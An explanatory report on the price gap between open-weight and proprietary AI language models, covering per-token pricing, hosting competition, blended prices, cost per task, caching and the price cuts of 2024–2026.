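# The price gap between open-weight and proprietary AI models of similar capability

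## What is being compared, and who sets the prices?

Large language models are programs that read and write text. Most companies that build products on them pay another firm to run the models and send it requests over the internet. That firm charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and publishes list prices per million tokens.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone with the hardware and a suitable licence can download and run the model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, keeps the weights secret, and only the developer and its licensed partners sell access. Some sources call these models "closed".

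Open-weight models have usually been much cheaper than proprietary ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that their tokens were about 84 percent cheaper on average in mid-2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that they were about 90 percent cheaper than proprietary models with equal test scores. However, proprietary developers cut their prices steeply in the second half of 2026.

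### Who sells access

Most developers sell their models through their own services. Some also license cloud companies to sell them. For example, Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on Azure, and Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's. Third-party hosts, such as Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra, run other companies' open-weight models and need no permission beyond the licence on the weights.

DeepSeek sells access to its models but also publishes their weights, so other companies can host the same models at different prices. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared eight sellers of one such model by cost per task, the average cost of finishing a task in a fixed test suite. A task cost $1.77 at DeepSeek, about $1.85 at the hosts Nebius and Novita, and $4.95 at Baseten. Baseten was faster than DeepSeek, taking 13.0 minutes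 a task compared with 19.3, but SiliconFlow cost more than DeepSeek ($2.52) and was also slower (35.8 minutes).

A study that records DeepSeek's own price measures something different from a study that records a third-party host's price. Not every buyer can use the lowest offer, either. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that a developer's own service often gives weaker data security guarantees than third-party hosts do. A customer with confidential data may therefore have to pay the host's price.

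Research on these prices relies heavily on data from three organisations. OpenRouter is a marketplace that forwards requests to many sellers through a single connection. It records each seller's prices, speed and reliability, and the number of tokens each model handles. In late 2025 it charged a 5.5 percent fee on purchases of credit and otherwise passed on the sellers' prices. Nagle and Yue put its share of the market at just under 1 percent. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tests models and sellers itself and combines the scores into its Intelligence Index. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of benchmark results from its own tests and from outside sources.

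### How a bill adds up

Input tokens are the text a customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model writes. Output usually costs more because a model can process a prompt in a single pass but has to write its answer one token at a time. The median output price on OpenRouter in 2025 was three times the input price, according to Demirer and colleagues. Many recent models also write intermediate steps before they answer, and some sellers meter these reasoning tokens separately. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* of September 2026 has no separate rate for them, so they count as output. Cache reads are input tokens that the seller processed for an earlier request and stored, and cost a small fraction of the normal input price.

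Suppose a coding assistant sends DeepSeek V4 Pro 100,000 tokens, 90,000 of them cached from the previous step, and the model writes 5,000 tokens, including reasoning. At DeepSeek's peak prices of September 2026, the 10,000 new input tokens cost 1.3 cents, the cache reads 0.4 cents and the output 2.0 cents, for a total of 3.7 cents. Without the cache, the same request would cost 15.2 cents.

To compare models on one number, analysts compute a blended price, which usually weights input and output prices three to one and excludes cache pricing. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at peak hours, the blended price is (3 × $1.32 + $3.96) / 4 = $1.98 per million tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it is $3.44 at the list prices of November 2025 ($1.25 for input and $10.00 for output).

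The blended price depends on how each type of token is weighted. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek*, a page on that company's models, uses seven parts cache reads, two parts input and one part output. The table applies both weightings to DeepSeek's prices and to those of a third-party host, taken from Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

| Price of DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 release ($ per million tokens) | Input | Cache read | Output | Blend 3:1 | Blend 7:2:1 |
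|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, peak (September 2026) | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 | 1.98 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak (September 2026) | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Doubleword, real-time (undated) | 1.32 | 0.13 | 3.96 | 1.98 | 0.75 |

Doubleword and DeepSeek charge the same at peak hours under the older recipe. Under the newer one, Doubleword is about 9 percent more expensive, and on the coding request above it would be 21 percent more expensive, because its cache reads cost three times as much. DeepSeek's peak rates apply for only 35 hours of the week, so its list price depends on when a request is made.

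Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, argue that a 3:1 blend suits little other than chat. They estimate that software agents use 5 to 15 input tokens for each output token, while reasoning models produce five or more output tokens for each input token. When they re-ranked 78 listings for a 20:1 workload, in which the model answers questions from retrieved documents, seven of the top ten listings under the 3:1 blend fell out of the top ten.

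Actual payments can differ even further from list prices. On December 1, 2026, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page listed input prices from $0.051 to $0.45. Including cache reads, the average price customers paid for input ranged from $0.007 to $0.21, a thirtyfold difference. The cache supplied 96 percent of input at the cheapest seller and 31 percent at the most expensive.

### Why hosts of open weights charge less

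Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer of a proprietary model has to recover that cost from customers. A host downloads open weights for free and pays only to run them. If its price leaves a comfortable profit, any other firm with suitable chips can download the same weights and undercut it. Customers lose little by switching, since both firms sell nominally the same model. Nagle and Yue argue that this competition drives prices towards marginal cost, the cost of serving one more token.

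A proprietary developer has competitors too, but it decides who may sell its model and on what terms, so it can hold the price above marginal cost. In late 2025 OpenRouter's customers could buy DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts, but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft.

Lower running costs may also explain some of the gap. Many large open-weight models have a sparse design, called mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a news item of August 2026. It therefore needs far less computation than a dense model of the same total size.

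It is hard to say how much of this saving reaches the price. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared list prices with active parameters across large open-weight models and found that models with similar active counts sold at different prices. Proprietary developers also keep their designs secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether proprietary models are any less sparse than open-weight ones.

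Figures on profit margins would help to separate markup from running costs. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition, but they observe prices and token counts, not what a token costs either a host or a developer. Hosts' prices are an imperfect guide to hosts' costs, because a host with investors behind it can sell at a loss for a while. (DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* page carries an announcement that the company has raised $107 million.)

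Some listings look like promotions. On November 23, 2026, a host called Relace offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter at $0.006 per million input tokens. That was barely above its cache-read price of $0.005, although processing new input takes computation that a cache read avoids. Eight days later, Relace still sold the model there, but no host charged less than $0.051 for input.

### Evidence of competition among hosts

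The market data fit the competitive account fairly well. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts and other sellers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the newcomers served open-weight models. The count is cumulative, so it includes any firm that has since left. In the last month of their data, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts and another 137 had only one, so hosts compete over a small group of popular models.

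Prices changed more often where hosts competed. In an average week, 5.5 percent of open-weight listings changed price, compared with 1.8 percent of proprietary ones. When Demirer and colleagues weighted the listings by use, the figures were 10.5 and 0.9 percent. Sellers of the same proprietary model charged nearly identical prices. For example, all five sellers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in Nagle and Yue's data charged the same price. Prices for the same open-weight model varied widely across hosts, with a standard deviation that in some cases reached 1.7 times the mean. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but Demirer and colleagues still found the variation surprisingly large for identical weights.

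By contrast, Li and colleagues found that most hosts of popular models on AI Ping, a Chinese routing service, charged within 5 percent of the developer's official price in the last quarter of 2025. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues examined a selection of popular models and a different set of hosts. Even on AI Ping, sending about 1.5 million requests for the model Qwen3-32B to selected hosts cost 37.8 percent less than the official price would have. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing saves money. Both patterns appear on OpenRouter's page of December 1, 2026, where 11 of the 33 standard listings for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were priced at exactly $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, while the 3:1 blended price across all 33 ranged from $0.18 to $0.79.

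Nagle and Yue also report a correlation of −0.23 between the number of hosts of an open-weight model and the logarithm of its price in September 2025. Models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, as expected, but the correlation is weak (the number of hosts accounts for about 5 percent of the variation) and does not prove that extra hosts lower prices. Small models are cheap to run and may attract more hosts for that reason. Nagle and Yue also used the lowest price that any host charged, and the lowest of sixteen prices will tend to be below the lowest of two even if the hosts set their prices independently.

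### When the same weights give different results

Hosts of the same model differ in more than price. Some generate answers several times faster than others, and some accept longer inputs. Some store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which saves memory and computation but can make the model less accurate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that high running costs give hosts an incentive to serve a smaller or quantized variant of the model they advertise.

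Epoch AI tested several open-weight models from 2025 at different hosts on GPQA Diamond, 198 difficult science questions, and found that the host was the largest source of variation in scores. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored around 80 percent at Together and Fireworks and below 40 percent at Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which cited Epoch AI's chart. Much of that gap came from hosts failing to return complete answers, rather than from differences in numerical precision. Some hosts refused requests under load, returned empty replies or cut answers off early, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers. It also found that hosts handled newly released models worse than established ones.

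In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a more controlled test. It ran the official weights on its own machines as a reference and put the same questions to each host. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within statistical error. With GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference score or less on a set of hard academic questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 22 percent on a test of using software tools, against 37 percent for the reference. The worst listings for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. Shorter answers also cost less, so a host can look cheap per task partly because its copy of the model generates less output.

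Gao and colleagues compared 19 listings of gpt-oss-120b, with blended prices from $0.20 to $0.65, and found that the six lower-precision listings scored an average of 9 points lower on a mathematics test. But they give the full range of scores on that test as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another, so the size of precision's effect is uncertain.

Providers that charge less for a model don't necessarily serve a worse version of it. On November 23, 2026, OpenRouter displayed GPQA Diamond scores for seven listings of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all between 89.1 and 91.0 percent. AtlasCloud had the highest score and charged less than half of Baseten's price.

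These differences affect any comparison that takes prices from one source and scores from another. Nagle and Yue use the lowest price that any host charges for a model, though they report similar results with the median. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities uses a model's highest score on each benchmark at any host. A price-performance chart that combined the two would show an open-weight model at a price and quality that perhaps no single host offers.

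## How much cheaper is an open-weight model that scores the same?

Estimates of the open-weight discount range from about 90 percent to less than zero. They differ partly because prices changed a great deal between estimates, and partly because analysts measured the discount in four ways: averaging what customers pay, fitting a regression to many models at once, comparing individual models with similar scores, and running models through the same tasks to add up the bills.

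| Measure | What it holds constant | Price of open-weight models relative to proprietary ones | Date of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-weighted average | Nothing about capability | 84% lower | May–September 2025 |
| Regression | Benchmark score and some other characteristics | 85–91% lower | December 6, 2025 |
| Matched models | Benchmark score, approximately | 91% lower (Qwen3 235B and GPT-4.1) | Summer 2025 |
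| Matched models | Benchmark score, approximately | 50–83% lower (three leading open-weight models) | April 2026 |
| Cost per task | Benchmark score and the set of tasks | 52% higher (GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna) | July 2026 |

### Average prices paid

Nagle and Yue took prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and weighted each model's price by the number of tokens it handled. On average across the weeks, open-weight models cost 15.66 percent as much as proprietary ones. In the pooled figures for the summer, open-weight models averaged $0.23 per million tokens and proprietary models $1.86, a discount of about 87 percent.

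These averages compare models of different capability. With the same weighting, the open-weight models scored 89.6 percent as high as the proprietary ones on GPQA, a science test, and 83.3 percent as high on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. More capable models usually cost more, so some of the price gap is due to the proprietary models' better performance.

The averages also depend on which models people choose. If two proprietary models cost $3.00 and $0.30 and each handles half of the tokens, the average price is $1.65. If customers move until the expensive model handles 80 percent, the average rises to $2.46 and the measured discount grows, although neither seller has changed its price.

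Nagle and Yue used only the input price for these comparisons, because input tokens greatly outnumber output tokens. That probably understates the cost of models with unusually expensive output, such as GPT-5.

### A regression across 152 models

Demirer and colleagues tried to remove the difference in capability with a regression, which estimates how price varies with several characteristics at once. They used the prices of 152 models on December 6, 2025, and fitted an equation of this form:

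ln(input price) = a + b × Intelligence Index score + d × open + other characteristics + error

The variable "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a proprietary one. The coefficient d is therefore the difference in log price between an open-weight and a proprietary model with the same score and other listed characteristics. The discount is 1 − exp(d).

| Characteristics held constant | Coefficient d | Discount |
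|---|---|---|
| Score, maximum input length, support for reasoning | −2.46 | 91% |
| The same, plus the model's age | −2.17 | 89% |
| The same, plus the developer | −2.00 | 86% |
| The same, with the effect of score allowed to vary by age | −1.91 | 85% |

Demirer and colleagues base their main discount figure on the coefficient of −2.00, which implies a discount of 86.5 percent (1 − exp(−2.00)). They round this to 87 percent in the text and 90 percent in the abstract. The rounding matters less than the uncertainty, since the standard error they report gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 94 percent.

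When the regression holds the developer constant, its estimate of the discount comes directly only from companies that offer both kinds of model. Google, for example, sells the proprietary Gemini models and publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Such companies may have their own reasons to keep the two product lines apart, so it is reassuring that the discount changes little when the regression ignores the developer.

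Nagle and Yue ran similar regressions on prices from July 2025 and found discounts between 74 and 88 percent, depending on which benchmarks they included. The number of models fell from 264 with no benchmarks to 82 with all of them, so the discounts differ because of the samples as well as the benchmarks.

A regression of this kind gives a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one. It also leaves out models without a score, which were about half of those in Demirer and colleagues' data but handled only 13 percent of tokens. The regression estimates an average price gap, but Demirer and colleagues found that prices differed by up to a factor of 100 at nearly any given score, so a buyer who picks a cheap proprietary model may face a much smaller gap than the average.

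### Pairs of models with similar scores

In the summer of 2025, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B cost $0.18 per million input tokens at its cheapest host, 91 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00. Nagle and Yue report that the Qwen model also scored higher on GPQA (75 percent against 67) and LiveCodeBench (52 against 46).

However, the result depends heavily on which models are compared. Nagle and Yue chose this pair to illustrate how popular proprietary models could be worse value than open-weight ones. They also note that many open-weight models had proprietary alternatives, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, that were cheaper than the proprietary models most customers used.

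A comparison from April 30, 2026, gives a smaller discount. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) covered three models released that month: Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, MiMo V2.5 Pro from Xiaomi, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They cost 50 to 83 percent less than the leading proprietary models. Nine of the 13 models on the price-performance frontier were open-weight.

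Artificial Analysis called the three models comparable in intelligence to the leading proprietary models, but the three scored 3 to 8 points lower on the Intelligence Index and much lower on some of its parts.

| Test (April 2026) | Three open-weight models | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 52–54 | 60 | 57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 34–36% | 44% | 45% |
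| TerminalBench Hard (agentic coding) | 43–46% | 61% | 54% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 4–12% | 27% | not given |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and invented answers) | −10 to +6 | +20 | +33 |

A combined score hides such differences because it is a weighted average. In the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, CritPt had a weight of 6 percent and the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 had a weight of 16 percent. A model that trailed by 20 points on CritPt would lose 1.2 points overall, which it could regain by leading by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The two models could then have the same overall score but differ greatly in usefulness to a buyer who needs help with physics research.

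The choice of tests can also change which models appear to match. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in October 2026, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. Even the 12-point gap understated the difference, because it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, and that model scored 46 before its weights had been released. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

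Results on a single test could be quite different from results on the full index. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists scores on that test of 28 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 25.7 percent for Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon. A buyer who matched models on FrontierCode alone would treat the two as near equals, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 18 points higher on the full index.

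The gap may be wider because developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not. The October version gave 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 40 percent in September and 20 percent in June. If open-weight models gained more from public questions than proprietary ones did, earlier comparisons matched them with proprietary models that were actually more capable, and so overstated the discount. But the October version also gave more weight to scientific research and realistic coding, where open-weight models may be weaker, and the change in the total score isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

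Old tests also stop separating good models from better ones once most models score close to the maximum, so a cheap model will seem to match an expensive one. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score.

### The cost of the same tasks

All the comparisons so far use prices per token, but models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis began to publish the cost per task of running the whole Intelligence Index:

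cost per task = (new input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cache-read price + output tokens × output price) / number of tasks

Some developers also charge a premium for writing tokens to the cache. OpenAI started doing so with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, charging 1.25 times the input price.

In the first results, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 a task, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8. But it scored only 44, while the other two scored 55 and 56.

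In a July comparison of models with closer scores, however, the open-weight model cost more per task. Scott's *The open-weight discount just evaporated. Recheck your build-vs-buy math* compared GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model, with Grok 4.5, a proprietary model from SpaceXAI. According to Scott's figures, credited to Towards AI, GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens and cost $0.37 per task, while Grok 4.5 used 14,000 tokens and cost $0.31.

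The token counts and the cost of Grok 4.5 match Artificial Analysis' publications, but the $0.37 for GLM-5.2 does not. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) put that cost at about $0.46 on June 16. A month later, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave $0.32, and *GLM-5.2 vs Grok 4.3*, which uses a slightly revised index, gives $0.44. Grok 4.5 was cheaper than GLM-5.2 by all of these figures, but the difference ranged from 3 to 33 percent.

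Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 at $2.00 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, compared with $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2. But Grok 4.5 used only 14,000 output tokens, which cost 8 cents at list prices, while GLM-5.2 used 43,000, which cost 19 cents. Of GLM-5.2's output tokens, 37,000 were reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, is a closer match for GLM-5.2 because both scored 51. The table uses costs Artificial Analysis published on July 17, 2026.

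| Model | Index score | Input / output price ($ per million tokens) | Blended price, 3:1 | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 51 | 1.40 / 4.40 | $2.15 | 43,000 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (proprietary) | 51 | 1.00 / 6.00 | $2.25 | under 35,000 | $0.21 |
| Grok 4.5 (proprietary) | 54 | 2.00 / 6.00 | $3.00 | 14,000 | $0.31 |

Luna's limit is the 35,000 output tokens that $0.21 buys at its price if the input costs nothing. GLM-5.2 was 4 percent cheaper than Luna by blended price but 52 percent more expensive per task.

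Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI had promised to publish by the end of July, scored 57 at $0.94 a task. It cost 48 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8 (which scored 56) but only 10 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol (which scored 59). In August, a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at roughly $0.028 a task, according to a chart described by the software developer Willison. OpenAI had by then cut Luna's prices by 80 percent. If Luna still used the same number of tokens, it cost about $0.042 a task, which would make DeepSeek's model a third cheaper.

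By November 17, 2026, proprietary developers had the advantage again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI made most of the models with the highest score at a given cost per task, and that Anthropic and Meta made the rest. None came from the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models.

Cost per task depends on the test suite and on how much reasoning the user allows, since many models offer several effort settings. A later release of DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.77 a task at DeepSeek in December 2026, compared with $0.04 in June on a different set of tasks. Cost per task also averages over all tasks, including those the model fails. Scott recommends cost per accepted result, which is the cost per task divided by the share of results the buyer can use. A model that costs $0.30 a task and succeeds three times in four costs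 $0.40 per success, excluding the cost of checking the failures.

### A coding agent's bill

Caching can affect cost as much as the number of tokens does. A coding agent resends the whole conversation to the model at each of its many short steps, so most of its input comes from the cache. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the prices of two cheap models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the first version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Suppose an agent uses 2,000,000 cached tokens, 50,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

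| Type of token | Number | GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 prices | DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 2,000,000 | $0.0200 (at $0.01 per million) | $0.0056 (at $0.0028) |
| New input | 50,000 | $0.0050 (at $0.10) | $0.0070 (at $0.14) |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.0100 (at $0.50) | $0.0056 (at $0.28) |
| Total | 2,070,000 | $0.0350 | $0.0182 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash's blended price is $0.175, 12.5 percent less than Luna's $0.20, but the bills differ by 48 percent because DeepSeek charged much less for cache reads.

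Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of what coding agents spend on tokens. In this example, cache reads make up 97 percent of the tokens but only 57 percent of Luna's bill and 31 percent of DeepSeek's. Woolf's range therefore seems to fit token counts better than spending, unless a session reuses its cache far more heavily than this one.

The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. DeepSeek V4 Flash would lose its price advantage if it needed 1.9 times as many tokens of every type. Models of similar ability can differ by that much. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well as coding agents, but Grok 4.5 used an average of 1.9 million tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 6.2 million. Each model ran in its own developer's software, which may account for some of the difference.

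Newer prices can reverse the result. On December 1, 2026, many hosts charged $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4 Flash. At those prices, the new input and the output in this example would cost 3.9 cents, which is more than Luna's whole bill even before adding cache reads. Some hosts charged less, so whether V4.1 Flash is cheaper than Luna depends on the host.

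### Why the measures disagree

Measuring price per task instead of per token explains only part of why the discount vanished. In the comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna, that change turned a 4 percent discount into a 52 percent premium, but 4 percent was already far below the 86 percent that Demirer and colleagues estimated for December 2025. Most of the gap between those two discounts comes from mid-2026 prices and the choice of models. Their regression compares the average open-weight model with the average proprietary one, including many that a careful buyer would reject, while Luna was one of the cheapest proprietary models at its level.

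The measures also suit different buyers. Usage-weighted averages are useful to a company that resells access to many models or lets its staff choose freely, because its total bill depends on how much each model is used. They are a poor guide to whether a particular switch would save money. A regression helps a company decide whether to support open-weight models at all, before it knows which ones it will use.

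A company that wants to replace a particular model needs to compare it with an open-weight model that scores the same, preferably on a test that resembles the company's own work. For simple jobs with short answers, such as sorting messages into categories, models use similar numbers of tokens, so list prices are a fair guide. For agents and reasoning models, cost per task is a better measure. A trial on the company's own tasks is better still, because it reflects the company's cache use, effort settings and failure rate.

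## Has the gap widened or narrowed since 2023?

The gap has alternately widened and narrowed. Several times since 2024, a cheap and capable release has given open-weight models the lead on value, but they have lost much of that lead within months as proprietary developers cut prices or launched cheaper models. The largest of these reversals came in the second half of 2026.

### Price cuts in 2024 and 2025

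In May 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek V2 and soon lowered its price to $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, or $0.175 blended. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the same month at $7.50 blended, half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, its flagship from late 2023. Cheaper proprietary models soon followed, according to *Prices Tumble*, a DeepLearning.AI article. By August, OpenAI was selling a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, for $0.26 blended, and Google eventually cut Gemini 1.5 Flash to $0.13. DeepSeek V2 was 98 percent cheaper than GPT-4o but a third more expensive than Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models differed in capability, so the figures show only how much the gap depended on which proprietary model was used for comparison.

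Proprietary developers made two more large cuts in 2025. In June, OpenAI reduced the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80 percent, from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output. Willison notes in *o3 price drop* that the model itself was unchanged and that an OpenAI employee attributed the cut to optimisation. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 for input and $25 for output, a third of the price of earlier Opus models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*.

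### Which models offered the best value

*Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (Village, 2026) provides the longest series that accounts for capability. It gives the share of budgets for which the most capable model a buyer can afford is open-weight.

| Year | End of March | End of June | End of September | End of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6% | 42% | 19% | 32% |
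| 2025 | 7% | 7% | 52% | 30% |
| 2026 | 26% | 41% | 20% | 3% (October 31) |

Village estimates each model's capability from public benchmarks and its cost per task from evaluators' test runs. It sets 201 budgets, from 1 percent to 300 percent of the cost of GPT-5 at high effort, and finds the most capable model within each. Each budget is about 2.9 percent larger than the one before, so half of them are below 17 percent of GPT-5's cost.

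A model on the frontier is the most capable choice for every budget between its own cost and that of the next more capable model, so one good release can take a large share of budgets. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the most capable choice for nearly half of all budgets in the week of its launch in September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most capable choice for nearly a third in June 2026, so a buyer had to spend about six times as much to get anything better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 are now the most capable choices for most of those budgets.

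The series shows which type of model leads on value, but it doesn't measure the size of the discount. If a proprietary model scores one point higher than an open-weight model and costs a cent less, the open-weight model doesn't lead at any budget, even though most buyers would barely notice the difference.

The latest figure also depends on the range of budgets. When Village widened the range to between 0.3 percent of GPT-5's cost and ten times that cost, the open-weight share on October 31 rose from 3 to 16 percent. To produce that rise, open-weight models must lead at about nine-tenths of the budgets added at the bottom, where Village says tiny models are still the best buy. Narrowing the range, or dropping models with scores on fewer than ten benchmark families, did not change the pattern.

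Village reconstructed the historical figures by using scores from October 31, 2026, for every date and adding models by release date. If it also used one cost per model, a model whose price was later cut would appear to have had the lower price since launch. Village sells data tools, including some that work inside Claude and ChatGPT, and the article also advertises them.

Artificial Analysis' charts broadly agree with Village's results. Open-weight models made up 9 of the 13 models on Artificial Analysis' April 2026 frontier, a much higher share than Village found for March or June, but Artificial Analysis used prices per token and counted models rather than budgets. Village's results look less dramatic when models are counted, since open-weight models made up 8 of 19 frontier models in June and still made up 5 of 21 in October.

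The proprietary models that cost less per task than GLM-5.2 in July were all released within eight days (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that every effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was on the frontier for cost per task. By mid-November, that frontier included no models from the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models.

### The price cuts of 2026

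DeepSeek was the first to cut, lowering the price of V4 Pro by 75 percent in May 2026, from $3.48 to $0.87 per million output tokens, according to Techzine. The largest proprietary cuts began in July.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input ($ per million tokens) | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 → 0.20 | 6.00 → 1.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 → 4.00 | 30.00 → 20.00 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
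| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna, compared with GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 → 0.10 | 1.20 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 → 2.00 | 20.00 → 10.00 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5, compared with Opus 5 | 5.00 → 4.00 | 25.00 → 20.00 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 (no change) | 10.00 (no change) | 0.20 → 0.10 |

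The dates and most of the cache-read prices come from Woolf's timeline. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* confirm the new prices of the models they cover.

The August price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion lasting until at least November 21, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI described the September prices as permanent, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

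The cuts to cache-read prices matter most for agents. At these prices, the coding session in the previous section would cost $1.75 with Opus 5 and $1.00 with Opus 5.5, a saving of 43 percent, which is close to the 40 percent that Anthropic estimates for typical work. The same session would cost $0.70 with GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

DeepSeek's prices rose over the same period. The next table compares blended prices for two DeepSeek product lines and two OpenAI product lines. The launch prices come from Woolf, the September prices from Franzen's table, and a July price for V4 Pro from Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*.

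| Product line | Earlier blended price ($ per million tokens) | Blended price on September 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash (open-weight) | 0.18 (V4, April) | 0.26 off-peak, 0.53 peak (V4.1) |
| OpenAI Luna (proprietary) | 2.25 (GPT-5.6, June) | 0.20 (GPT-6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 0.54 (July) | 0.99 off-peak, 1.98 peak |
| OpenAI Sol (proprietary) | 11.25 (GPT-5.6, June) | 4.00 (GPT-6) |

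Before the cuts, Luna cost about 13 times as much per token as DeepSeek's Flash model. By late September, Luna cost 24 percent less than Flash did at off-peak rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been 95 percent cheaper than Sol, but by September it was only 50 to 75 percent cheaper, depending on the hour. The models also changed, so part of DeepSeek's price increase may reflect better versions.

Some of the cheapest open-weight models still had a price advantage. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash had a blended price of $0.175, slightly less than GPT-6 Luna's. But Meta offered its proprietary Muse Spark for $0.125 at a special "Contributor" rate.

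### Why did proprietary prices fall?

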